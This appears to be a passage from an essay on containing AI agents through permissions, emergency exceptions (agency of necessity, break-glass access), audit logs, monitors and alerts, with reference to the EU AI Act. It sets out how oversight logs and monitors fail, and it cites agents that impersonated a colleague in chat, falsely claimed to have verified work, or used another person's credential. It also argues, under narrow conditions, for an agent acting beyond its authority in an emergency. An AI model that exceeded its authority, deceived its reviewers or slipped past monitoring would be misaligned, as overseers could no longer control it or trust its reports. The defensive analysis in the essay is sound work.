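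Enforced limits become more valuable as agents gain access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training has reduced the likelihood, but Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which Anthropic would have refused a year earlier. If agents cross a permission boundary 20 times less often but each crossing does 100 times as much damage, the expected loss is five times larger. A narrower credential reduces the damage even when the agent's judgement fails.

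### Instructions lost in a long conversation

A stated boundary can also disappear during a run. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces older messages with a summary. Claude Code calls this compaction. If the engineer wrote "don't touch production" early in the run, a later summary may list the tasks the agent has finished but leave out that instruction.

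According to Anthropic, auto mode's classifier looks for the user's limits in the conversation at every check instead of storing them as rules. If the message that sets a limit drops out of the conversation, both the agent and the classifier lose that limit. While the message is there, only the user can lift the limit. If the user wrote "wait until I review", the agent can't decide for itself that the review has happened.

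Long runs make this more likely. If each compaction has a 95% chance of keeping an instruction, the instruction has about a 60% chance of surviving ten compactions.

Losing a permission from the summary does less harm than losing a prohibition. If the summary drops "you may delete cust_tmp_2", the classifier will probably block the deletion, and the engineer will find out in the morning. If it drops "don't touch production", the software reports no error, and an action the engineer had forbidden may run. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred lists of permissions to lists of prohibitions for much the same reason.

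A deny rule survives compaction, but some limits are too vague to write as one, such as "don't delete anything a customer might still need". The engineer can put these in the project's standing instructions, which the classifier receives along with the conversation, so they should survive too. The software could also copy every limit the user states into a separate list and add it back, word for word, after each summary.

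## When acting first and recording it is justified

A limit can be wrong for the situation even if every summary preserves it. Suppose the engineer told the overnight agent to ask before buying anything. At 2 a.m., the disk that holds an online shop's orders is nearly full, and in half an hour the shop will stop taking orders. Renting more storage for $20 would prevent this, but the engineer is asleep. The shop usually takes about $3,000 in orders before 8 a.m.

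If the agent rents the storage and leaves a note, it exceeds its authority, but most engineers would be glad that it did. The case for letting an unauthorised action run is strongest when obeying the rule does real damage, nobody can answer in time, and the owner can cancel the purchase later. Judges first dealt with this problem in human agents, starting with ships' captains who ran out of money in foreign ports.

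### What human agents may do without asking

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. Because principals rarely spell out every step, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, gives agents authority for acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives" (as reproduced by Open Casebook). This authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands those objectives when deciding how to act. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) suggests that an agent with an urgent delivery and no instructions about cost probably has implied authority to use an expensive courier. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) predicts that AI agents will need similar discretion because their instructions will also be incomplete.

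The storage case is harder than the courier case because the engineer did give an instruction about buying things. The Restatement's sentence doesn't mention emergencies, so under it an emergency matters only if it changes what the agent can reasonably think the principal wants. American textbooks state a separate rule for emergencies. According to Lumen Learning, if something unforeseen happens and the agent has no practical way to reach the principal, the agent may do what is reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss, even if the act would normally need specific permission.

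English judges developed their own doctrine, agency of necessity. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes it as a narrow category that doesn't depend on the principal's consent. In *F v West Berkshire Health Authority*, a case about medical treatment without consent, Lord Goff (1989) drew its requirements from older commercial disputes. The agent must need to act when it isn't practicable to communicate with the principal, and must do what a reasonable person would do in the principal's best interests. The older cases also require good faith. Lord Goff added that nobody may intervene against the principal's known wishes, or when a more appropriate person is available and willing to act.

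An agent doesn't know its principal's wishes when a permission check crashes, a rule is missing or a question goes unanswered, but it does know them when a deny rule applies. It could therefore plead necessity in the first three cases, but hardly ever after a refusal.

Some American states give agents more freedom. California's Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets an agent disobey instructions when this is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to communicate with the principal. Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) has almost the same rule. A human agent in either state could probably rent the storage.

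### The horse, the tomatoes and the furs

The best-known English case is *Great Northern Railway Co v Swaffield* (1874). Swaffield sent a horse by rail to a station at Sandy. It arrived late at night, and the railway company lodged it in a livery stable. Swaffield didn't collect it the next morning, and he would give instructions only if the company accepted all responsibility for storing and delivering the horse. After four months the company took the horse to his farm and successfully sued him for the stable's charges. One of the judges, Chief Baron Kelly, said the company's only other choice was to leave the horse at the station or in the road, where it would be a danger to itself and other people.

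An Australian textbook (Thomson Reuters, 2021) uses the case to illustrate agency of necessity and treats the railway as having met four criteria. One requires that contacting the owner be impossible or extraordinarily difficult, which doesn't fit the facts, since the company spent four months in dispute with him. Lord Sumption's reading in the UK Supreme Court's *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012) is more convincing. He found "no emergency and no agency" in the horse's case and explained it by the law of bailment, which governs people who hold someone else's property. The railway still had a duty to look after the horse after its contract ended, so it had a right to recover the cost.

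On this reading, the law has two thresholds. Someone already looking after another person's property may spend money to preserve it if the owner is reachable but gives no instructions. But anyone who wants to bind the owner to a contract with a third party must show that communicating with the owner was impossible.

A designer could copy this distinction. When nobody answers, the agent might keep a rented server running so that the data on it survives, but not commit the owner to anything new. The extra storage is a new commitment, so it would have to meet the stricter test.

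The railway in *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921) failed that test. LawTeacher's *Agency by Necessity Law* (2021), a student essay, describes the case. The company had agreed to carry tomatoes from the Channel Islands to London, by ship to Weymouth and then by train. Bad weather delayed the ship for three days, and a strike at Weymouth added two more. By then some of the tomatoes had gone bad, and the company sold the load because it thought they wouldn't reach Covent Garden market fit to sell. The owner won damages because the company could have asked for instructions when the ship reached Weymouth.

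Selling may well have been the right decision, and the owner might have agreed to it, but the company lost because it didn't ask the owner. An agent that can ask has to ask, even when it is confident of the answer.

The opposite happened in *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock* (1924), which LawTeacher also describes. A London firm was holding furs for a buyer in Romania during the First World War, and the German occupation made communication impossible. The firm sold the furs locally and also lost, because the furs were rising in value and the buyer was willing to wait, so the sale was not necessary. The court also found that the firm had acted in bad faith.

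The overnight deletion resembles the sale of the furs because the engineer can't answer at two in the morning, but the test data will be just as easy to delete at eight.

### When the principal is a message away

The doctrine dates from a time when a captain might wait months for a letter. Lord Sumption recounts an 1873 case in which the captain of the *Argos* brought petroleum to Le Havre during the Franco-Prussian War and found the port full of munitions and closed to flammable cargo. He took the petroleum back to London, and the shippers had to pay for the return voyage. The judges said he would have had no authority to take it back if he could have obtained instructions. In 1989, Lord Goff wrote that modern communications had overcome captains' difficulty in getting instructions.

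Vollans argues in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* that the main limit on the doctrine is now the strict test of what counts as necessary, rather than mobile phones and email. Both limits matter for an AI agent. It can send a message within a second, so it has almost no excuse for not asking, but the message may sit unread on a silenced phone. The exception should depend on whether a reply can arrive before the loss occurs.

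An employer can therefore make the exception rarer by making people easier to reach. If an on-call engineer answers within half an hour nine times out of ten, only a tenth of the emergencies with a half-hour deadline are left for the agent to handle alone. The on-call engineer is also the "more appropriate person" in Lord Goff's test.

The German Civil Code sets out a sequence of steps that software could follow. It lets an agent depart from instructions if the principal would presumably approve, but the agent must first notify the principal and wait for a decision unless delay is dangerous (translated in LawEuro's *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*). LawEuro's *Title 13. Agency without specific authorisation* contains a similar duty for people who step in without any authority.

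In the disk example, the agent would send its question at two o'clock, say what it plans to do, and rent the storage at 2:25 if nobody has replied. It would act because the shop is about to stop, not because it takes silence as consent. Getting no reply about the test data would therefore not authorise it to do anything.

A false emergency is harder to guard against. Vollans points out that someone who buys cargo from a captain can't tell whether the captain really tried to reach the owner, and can't rely on the captain's word about his own authority. A permission check that makes exceptions for emergencies has the same problem if it relies on the agent's description. An attacker could plant a false "disk full" warning in a file the agent reads, so the check should measure the free space itself.

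### Optimistic access control

Computer scientists have proposed a broader exception. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) describes a worker with a deadline who arrives early and finds that the printer's settings have changed. The system administrator cannot be found. The worker would not normally have permission to edit the printer's configuration file, but in this case a refusal means a missed deadline.

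Povey divides actions into legitimate ones, which the rules allow; dangerous ones, which the rules forbid; and questionable ones, which may be reasonable but need privileges the user doesn't normally have. Ordinary access control refuses questionable actions. Optimistic access control allows and records them, and an administrator reverses any that turn out to be wrong. It still blocks dangerous actions, so it is much stricter than bypass mode with a log.

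Acting first and recording it is justified only if every action has a compensating action that returns the data to a valid state, and somebody has certified this before the system runs the action. The system must identify each user and check that an administrator has authorised that user for the action. It must then record everything needed to reconstruct and reverse the action in an append-only log, which users can add to but not change.

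A way to undo the action is in place before it runs. Povey's prototype for the Solaris operating system, tudo, intercepts a program's requests to the operating system and can save what an administrator would need to restore the files the program changes. A worker could change a printer's settings to fix it, and an administrator could later restore the old ones.

Povey suggests that a program nobody can certify as trustworthy can still run with permission to change files, provided that the system can detect and reverse those changes. This comes close to describing a coding agent, and it is a good argument for letting one edit files under version control without asking. The argument doesn't cover an agent that can also send those files to someone, because restoring the files wouldn't undo the disclosure.

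Povey thought the risk of fraud outweighed the benefit of this approach in accounting and finance. He saw a better case for it in health care, where people work together under time pressure and may prefer to clean up mistakes afterwards.

### Breaking the glass

Hospitals make this kind of exception with a "break-glass" control, named after the pane over a fire alarm. It lets a doctor open the record of an unconscious patient who isn't assigned to her, and logs that she did. If the software refused, she might give a drug to which the patient is fatally allergic.

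*Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) argues that clinicians need to bypass access control in emergencies because care is often too unpredictable for strict rules, and that the availability of information matters more than privacy in a crisis. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) argues more generally that too little access amounts to a denial of service for people trying to do their jobs.

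In *Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems*, Ferreira (2010) added a break-glass step to a standard access-control model and tested it in a hospital on reports containing genetic information. Users chose a reason from a list or wrote their own. Her earlier prototype had a page for manually resetting the control after someone had used it. Resetting it keeps one emergency from leaving a record open indefinitely.

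The earlier comparison between failing open and failing closed shows why hospitals accept this exception. If refusing a proper request does 1,000 times as much harm on average as allowing an improper one, the exception is worthwhile even if 99% of the people who use it are just curious. For an agent that tidies databases, refusing a proper request rarely does that much more harm than allowing an improper one.

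Unlike a change to the printer settings, a look at a medical record can't be reversed, because someone who has read a neighbour's diagnosis will remember it. Break-glass access instead relies on the serious harm that refusing could do, and on people's fear of losing their jobs if they misuse it, which depends on somebody checking the log.

### Four assumptions about the user

Optimistic and break-glass access both work best under four conditions:

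- Most requests are legitimate, and exceptions are rare.
- Somebody can undo the damage.
- The log identifies who acted.
- People who misuse the exception face punishment.

Most agent requests seem to be legitimate, but they aren't rare. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, the automated reviewer approved nearly all the actions outside the sandbox, but at that rate 100 runs of 500 actions would produce 3,600 exceptions. An administrator can easily judge one edit to a printer file, but can't give much thought to each of 3,600 exceptions. An attacker who has planted instructions can also make a single agent send improper requests all night, so a low average rate of improper requests doesn't rule out a run with many.

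An agent's speed makes the damage harder to undo. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 2,160 actions between 2 and 8 a.m. If it corrupts a table of prices at 2, it may spend the rest of the night sending invoices with the wrong prices, and restoring the table won't correct those invoices. A designer can limit this by capping the number of actions an agent may take after an exception until someone has reviewed the exception. A cap doesn't help when a single action can do the damage, as it did at PocketOS.

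Identification is easier to get right, though many set-ups would get it wrong. If the overnight agent uses the token it found, the database may log the name of the token's owner, perhaps a colleague who doesn't know the agent exists. Giving every agent and every run its own credential solves most of this problem. The log also has to be stored where those credentials can't be used to alter it, because an agent with root-level access may be able to delete the record of what it did.

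#### Punishment

Punishment is where the comparison with people is weakest. A nurse who is tempted to look up a neighbour has something to gain, *g*, and runs a risk *k* of being caught and suffering a loss *L*. Deterrence works if

*kL* > *g*.

If losing their job would be 1,000 times worse for a hospital employee than leaving their curiosity unsatisfied, checking one access in 100 is more than enough to deter them. A log that people rarely read can therefore prevent a lot of misuse by staff.

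An agent has no job or professional licence to lose, and its run may be over before anyone opens the log. If *L* is close to zero, checking more often makes no difference. Developers can penalise the same behaviour in training, but only if somebody finds and reports the action, and the penalty changes only a later version of the model. This is more like correction than deterrence. Telling an agent that someone will read its log might improve its behaviour, since a model may act differently when it suspects a test, but the warning is only a stated boundary.

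The threat of punishment can still influence the people responsible for the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes liability for exceeding authority as one way the law limits human agents. Software has no money to pay damages, so any liability must fall on the company that runs it or the developer that built it. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that principals often try to escape liability by arguing that the agent exceeded its authority. If that defence worked for software, an injured customer might have nobody to sue. A company that expects to pay damages has a reason to issue narrower tokens and assign somebody to read the log. It makes those decisions before the run, and they don't make the agent itself more careful during it.

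### How much harm a record can remove

Without deterrence, a record reduces the harm from an action only if someone reads it and repairs the damage. The share of the harm it removes is

*p* × *r* × *u*,

where *p* is the chance that someone reads the entry in time to act on it, *r* is the chance that the reader recognises the problem, and *u* is the share of the damage that the reader can still undo. If these are 5%, 80% and 50%, the record removes 2% of the harm.

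The figures are only illustrative, but they show where effort would help most:

| Improvement | Share of harm removed |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| The reader recognises every problem | 2.5% |
| All the damage is reversible | 4% |
| Someone reads 80% of entries in time | 32% |

Reading the log sooner would probably help even more than the last row suggests, because an engineer can usually undo more of a mistake found after a minute than of one found after a week. But if the agent has emailed customer records to a stranger, *u* and the product are both close to zero, however soon someone reads the log.

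The formula leaves out the benefit of preventing repeats. An engineer who reads the log too late to repair anything can still fix the rule that allowed the action. If the same fault would otherwise recur every night for a month, that fix could prevent most of the total harm.

A record also changes the comparison between blocking an action and letting it run. With *q*, *c* and *d* as before, and a record that removes a share *v* of the harm, letting the action run costs less on average when

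*q* < *c* / (*c* + (1 − *v*)*d*).

In the earlier example, with *c* at $1 and *d* at $10,000, a record that removes 2% of the harm only raises the threshold from one forbidden attempt in 10,000 to one in 9,800. If a developer reads every change before using it, recognises 80% of the problems and can undo all of them, the threshold rises to one in 2,000. That still leaves little room for error when the damage is so large.

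In the shop's disk example, the agent should rent the storage unless more than 99% of such alarms are false, because refusing costs $3,000 if the emergency is real and renting wastes $20 if it isn't. This holds even if nobody reads the log, provided a spending cap stops the agent from renting more storage every ten minutes until morning.

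## Whether anyone reads the log

Renting the extra storage is worthwhile even if nobody reads the log, but few exceptions are as worthwhile as that one. Break-glass access to medical records depends on users fearing that somebody will check the log, and hospitals that relied on it soon had more entries than anyone could check.

### Too many exceptions to audit

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed the access logs of a hospital records system that made heavy use of such exceptions and required clinicians to give a reason for them. They found that the exceptions were too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions. They also judged it infeasible to audit the log for misuse, because the log was huge and many of the reasons came from a ready-made list or explained nothing.

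*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis, gives counts from Rostad's later doctoral work on eight hospitals in central Norway. In one month, staff used the general exception 54,096 times and a separate emergency exception 67 times. The thesis puts these at 17% and 0.07% of all record openings, but those percentages imply different totals, about 318,000 and 96,000, so the counts are safer to use. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* probably describes the same logs. It reports that about 45% of users had opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves.

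If a reviewer spends two minutes on each entry, 54,096 entries take about 1,800 hours, or a month's work for a dozen people. The 67 emergency entries take a little over two hours. Under Norway's security code for health care, hospitals are supposed to follow up every emergency use, which is realistic when there are so few. Hospitals can audit an exception only if staff rarely need it. The 3,600 exceptions that 100 Codex-like runs would produce in a night are closer to routine use.

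The reasons in the log don't help much either. Hystad cites a project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, in which a third of the heaviest users of the exception didn't consciously choose a reason from the list. By contrast, an AI agent's language model can easily produce a fluent, specific reason for anything, so a reviewer learns more from facts that the surrounding software records itself, such as which task the run belonged to and whose credential the agent used.

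#### What the log does to honest users

An unread log could still deter people who don't know that nobody reads it, but it didn't deter everyone in Norway. In one survey that Hystad cites, 17.6% of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers admitted reading a record without a professional reason at least once. In another, 13.6% of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital did. The true shares are probably higher, since people tend to under-report their own misconduct.

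In the Oslo survey, 14.7% also agreed at least partly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they should have read for their work. A log can therefore interfere with treatment even if it fails to stop snooping.

### Letting software sort the entries

Hospitals have had more success when software analyzes the log first. For *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Fabbri and LeFevre worked with the University of Michigan Health System, whose records software logged over four million accesses in one week. Hospitals commonly opened such logs only after a complaint or to check who had looked up a celebrity's records.

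Fabbri and LeFevre's method looks for a legitimate reason for each access elsewhere in the hospital's database:

1. The software starts from the patient whose record someone opened.
2. It searches for a chain of database entries that leads from the patient to the person who opened the record. For example, Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, and Nurse Nick works with Dr Dave.
3. It keeps the types of chain that explain many accesses, and an administrator reviews them.
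4. Any access without such a chain stays on the list of suspicious ones.

This explained over 94% of the four million weekly accesses, leaving up to 240,000 a week unexplained. At one minute each, checking 240,000 accesses would take 100 people working full time.

An explained access can also be improper. A nosy colleague in the right department has the same chain as one with a reason to look. In one type of chain, the explanation is that the same person has opened the record before, so someone who snoops once would have an explanation for every later visit.

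A pilot project at Oslo University Hospital ranked accesses instead. According to Hystad, the project defined 17 patterns that might indicate snooping, tested eight of them, and scored about 7.3 million record look-ups. Managers followed up 29 of the 150 look-ups that scored especially high, or nearly one in five. The ranking reduced an unmanageable log to a list that one person can read in a day.

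The pilot doesn't show how much snooping the software missed. Ranking accesses by how unusual they look will also tend to miss snooping by a colleague on the same ward. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists logs with too little context and a lack of validated metrics among the gaps in early research on such audits.

Explanation could work well for agents, because companies usually have a record of what each run is for. In the overnight run, the chore list mentions test data. If the company's inventory labels "cust_tmp_2" as test data, the two records together link the deletion to the task. No record links the run to a colleague's token, so using the token would stay on the list for review. The agent must not be able to create these links itself, such as by opening a ticket that asks for the deletion. Norwegian hospitals have the same concern about staff,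 and their records standard calls for reports that can expose someone who invented a treatment decision in order to open a patient's record.

### Breaches that other people noticed

Companies have also had trouble finding intruders in their own logs. Security Magazine (2010) reported that 86% of the victims in Verizon's breach report that year had evidence of the breach in their log files, but most took months to detect it. A third party discovered the breach in 61% of cases. Security Magazine concluded that a simple review of the logs would have exposed nearly 90% of the breaches.

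That conclusion benefits from hindsight. An investigator who knows that an intruder used a certain account on a certain night can find the relevant lines quickly. The company's staff would have had to pick them out from millions of others without knowing the account, the date, or even that there had been an intruder. The 86% still shows that collecting more data wouldn't have helped most of these companies much, since they already had what they needed.

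More recent figures are better. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers breaches that the security company, which belongs to Google, investigated in 2025:

| Who first reported the breach | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

A year earlier, organisations had detected 43% of breaches themselves. Verizon and Mandiant investigated different sets of victims, so the two reports don't establish a trend since 2010. Mandiant's 52% also includes both breaches that staff found after an automatic alert and breaches they found by searching. Nearly half of these organisations still learned of the breach from somebody else.

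Intruders in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days for espionage groups and for North Koreans hired as remote IT workers. An agent taking one action every ten seconds would take about 121,000 actions in 14 days.

Unlike intruders, though, most agents don't try to stay hidden, so a company should usually notice an agent's mistakes sooner than an intrusion. The loss of its production database would have been hard for PocketOS to miss. The comparison with intruders applies better when the damage doesn't interrupt anything, such as when an agent copies customer records to the wrong place or slightly corrupts a table of prices.

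### Reading an agent's transcript

An agent's log is usually a transcript of its messages, tool calls and results. Reading 500 actions at ten seconds each takes 83 minutes, so one person could review five runs of that length in a working day. That would be a reasonable amount of time to spend on a risky run if the reviewer could reliably find what went wrong by reading the transcript.

#### What people find

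Twelve people judged an agent's answers in the display experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary display and 13 of 24 with the clearer one. Accuracy was slightly higher with the clearer display only because people rejected fewer correct answers.

Participants missed almost half of the errors, even though they spent nearly four minutes on each answer, could use a web browser to check it, and knew that their job was to judge it. An engineer skimming last night's transcripts would probably miss more, especially since far fewer than half of ordinary runs should contain a serious error.

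An earlier experiment in the same project suggests one reason. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The displays came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But a transcript mostly describes process, and each step towards deleting 3,000 rows can look sensible.

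Reviewers also disagree about which steps are wrong. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had trained annotators mark the faulty steps in long agent runs and give evidence for each one. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.538. Kappa compares how often people agree (*A*) with how often they would agree by chance (*E*):

*κ* = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose each of two reviewers marks 10% of the steps as wrong. With a kappa of 0.538, they agree on about 92% of all steps, mostly because both leave the ordinary ones unmarked. But when one reviewer marks a step as wrong, the other marks it only about 58% of the time. A company that disciplines its suppliers or retrains its agents based on one reviewer's judgement should expect a second reviewer to disagree about many of the steps marked wrong.

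People agree far more often about whether a run succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students used a written list of requirements for each task to judge runs by agents that operate a computer. Pairs of annotators agreed on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.88. Both annotators could be wrong, but specific questions evidently give more consistent answers than an open search for errors. A company could therefore give its reviewers a short list of questions, such as "Did the agent use a credential that nobody issued to this run?" and "Did it delete anything outside the folders named in the task?"

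#### What the transcript contains

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the source of each failure. In 72% of them, the transcript contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents therefore failed to act on available evidence in about 63% of all the failures, much like the breached companies that had evidence in their log files.

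In one example outside those 95 runs, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", then sent the question to somebody else. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who looked at the list of chat users would have seen the problem.

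The median failure began 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before it became visible was 67% of the run's length. In a six-hour run starting at midnight, the mistake would happen at about 1 a.m. and become visible at about 5 a.m. A reviewer would have about four hours to step in before then, but only if they read the transcript during the run.

These were mostly question-answering research runs, and many were short, so the proportions may differ for an agent that edits files overnight. The annotations were also made by a language model, Claude. In 37 of the 88 runs where humans had labeled the decisive mistake, Claude placed the origin earlier than the labeled step. This may be because the human annotators were looking for the step whose correction would have saved the run rather than the first error.

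A simple text search of one set of 58 runs showed that in 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider had crashed the lead agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who had labelled these runs mostly blamed other agents. Searching for crashes, refusals and missing steps takes little effort, and a company should do it on every transcript before it asks a person to read any.

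#### Models as readers

A language model can read every transcript without tiring, but a correct result can lead it to overlook errors. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a research agent that found the right essay title but falsely claimed to have verified every detail. Many of the model reviewers reported no errors, apparently because the answer was correct. Others, including versions of GPT-5.4, identified the unsupported steps.

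This weakness matters at a permission boundary, where an agent can get the right result in a forbidden way. If the overnight agent uses a colleague's token to delete exactly the stale test data it was meant to delete, a reviewer who starts from the outcome will find nothing wrong. One possible remedy is to hide the outcome from the model and ask it only whether the agent had authority for each action.

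A model also reads only the transcripts it receives, and Anthropic's first search for incidents left out a set that contained one.

### Logs that raise an alarm

Most of the logs discussed so far are archives, which someone has to open to read. A log can also trigger an alert, which sends a particular entry to a particular person when it appears. Both kinds of log may contain the same entries, but an alert makes it much more likely that someone reads the important ones while they can still undo the damage.

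According to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*, patients in Denmark can read the log of who has opened their medical record. If a family doctor or specialist with no treatment relationship opens it, the patient also receives a letter. The software infers the relationship from hospital admissions, payments to family doctors and referrals. Regular audits of random samples supplement the letters. Denmark detects a small number of abuses each year, some serious enough to end in a criminal sentence.

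The letter goes to the person who has the most reason to care and who probably knows whether the visit was legitimate. A company can do the same by sending alerts about a token to its owner. The owner can judge a message like "An agent used your database token at 2:04 to delete 3,000 rows" in a few seconds, even if they know nothing about the agent. A central security team would first have to find out whose token it was and whether the owner had agreed.

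#### How many alerts are real

Alerts fail when there are too many of them. With *q* as the share of actions that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the monitor flags, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags, the share of alerts that are real is

*qr* / (*qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

Suppose a company's agents take 500,000 actions a night, of which five are harmful. A monitor that flags 90% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, the false-block rate Anthropic measured for its classifier, would raise about 2,000 alerts, of which about one in 445 would be real. For one alert in five to be real, the monitor would have to flag at most about one harmless action in 28,000.

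A false-alarm rate that works well for blocking actions is far too high for waking people up. An agent that is wrongly blocked loses a few seconds retrying or finding another way, while an engineer who is wrongly woken loses sleep and is more likely to ignore the next alert. The company can send people only the highest scores, as the Oslo pilot did, or limit alerts to events that should almost never happen, such as an agent using a credential that nobody issued to it.

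Mandiant gives a reason to worry about the alerts that a company filters out. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to a second group. The median time to that handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, so Mandiant advises companies to treat minor alerts as urgent. No person can respond to every minor alert, let alone in 22 seconds, but software can suspend the run or withdraw the credential and let a person decide afterwards whether to restore it. The same response makes sense when an agent behaves suspiciously, provided the run can safely stop at that point.

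When a single action does all the damage, an alert sent afterward can't prevent it. A call that deletes a database and its backups, for example, finishes before anyone can respond. Such actions need a check before they run, because an alert can only let people start the repair sooner.

A company can check how well its alerts work by giving a test agent a decoy token and timing how long somebody takes to ask about it. If nobody has asked after a week, the company is storing logs but not monitoring them.

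### What an unread log is good for

An archive is still worth keeping, mainly to reconstruct what happened once something else has revealed a problem. Mandiant warns that a company with gaps in its logs may be unable to determine how much an intruder took, and may therefore have to assume the worst and disclose it to customers. If an agent sends one customer's file to the wrong address, a complete log lets the company notify that customer rather than every customer.

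The log has to be kept until someone needs to read it. Mandiant found that intruders who used the stealthy tool BRICKSTORM stayed in victims' systems for 393 days on average, while companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. An accountant who discovers a corrupted price at the end of the financial year could likewise find that the relevant log has been deleted.

Logs also support accountability. US law requires hospitals to record who opened a patient's file and when, so a patient who suspects improper access can ask for an investigation. The equivalent for an agent is a log that identifies who started the run and who issued the credential.

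The most neglected use of the log may be to improve the rules. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in the hospital's log were a good starting point for working out how staff could get the access they needed without exceptions. Rostad's thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, used audit data this way and concluded that permissions should follow the process of care. The log's size helps here, because a common need appears thousands of times and a sample is enough to find it.

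An engineer could do the same with an agent's exceptions. If 2,000 of 3,600 are requests to download packages from the same trusted site, one allow rule removes more than half of the log and makes the rest easier to read. The rule should be narrow, since a frequent request isn't necessarily safe.

### When the log itself fails

Logging can fail when the disk fills up, the network drops, or an intruder switches it off. The designer again has to choose whether the agent carries on without a record or stops.

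The US standards agency NIST covers logging failures in control AU-5 of its security catalogue, SP 800-53. An organisation must alert named staff within a set time when logging fails, and decide in advance what else the system will do, such as shut down, overwrite the oldest entries or stop recording. Stricter optional versions add a warning before storage runs out, a full or partial shutdown, or a second place to log.

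Windows offers the strictest choice as a setting, "Audit: Shut down system immediately if unable to log security audits", which is off by default. When it is on, a computer that can't write to its security log halts, and an administrator has to deal with the log before other people can use the machine again. Little can then happen unrecorded, but anyone who can generate enough logged events, for instance through failed logins, may be able to fill the log and stop the computer. That risk may be acceptable for a machine with military secrets, but few online shops would take it.

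For an agent, the better choice depends on why the action was allowed. If a rule permits an action anyway, such as editing a file in the working folder, the agent can usually continue while the software stores the entries locally and sends them later. If the action is acceptable only because someone will be able to review it, the justification disappears with the log, and the software should refuse. It can enforce this by writing the entry first:

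```
function run_if_recorded(action):
    saved = log.write("about to run", action)
    if not saved:
        return REFUSE          # no record, no exception
    result = run(action)
    log.write("finished", action, result)
    return result
```

The software writes an "about to run" entry before an action and a "finished" entry after it. If the second write fails, the action has already happened, but the log still has the first entry. An engineer who finds an "about to run" entry with no "finished" entry after it knows to check whether the action took effect. If the software wrote only a single entry at the end, a crash between the action and that write would leave no record of the action.

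If the shop's agent keeps its log on the same disk as the orders, it can't log the storage rental when the disk is full, so the function above refuses the one action that would help. The designer can avoid this by keeping the log on another machine and having the agent email the engineer as a second record if that machine doesn't respond.

Mandiant recommends sending log entries to a central store immediately, so that an intruder who controls one computer can't erase them, and raising an alert when a log unexpectedly stops. The alert is easy to forget, because a log that has stopped looks much like one with no activity to record. Equifax didn't notice for months that its inspection device had stopped inspecting. The software can write a short entry every minute even when the agent is idle, and a separate machine can raise the alert when the entries stop.

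### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires some of this for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Three of its articles concern logs and stopping a system.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system's operation, and to keep the logs under their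 control for at least six months in most cases.

The duty to monitor in Article 26 comes closest to requiring that somebody read the log, but it sets no deadline for reading an entry. A company could keep every log for six months, open them only after complaints, and argue that it had monitored the system in other ways. Six months is shorter than the 393 days that some of the intruders Mandiant reported on stayed. A stop button that leaves customer records split between two tables arguably doesn't meet the requirement for a safe state.

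None of the three articles applies yet. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products such as machinery. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one reason for the delay is to give companies the technical standards and guidelines before they have to comply.

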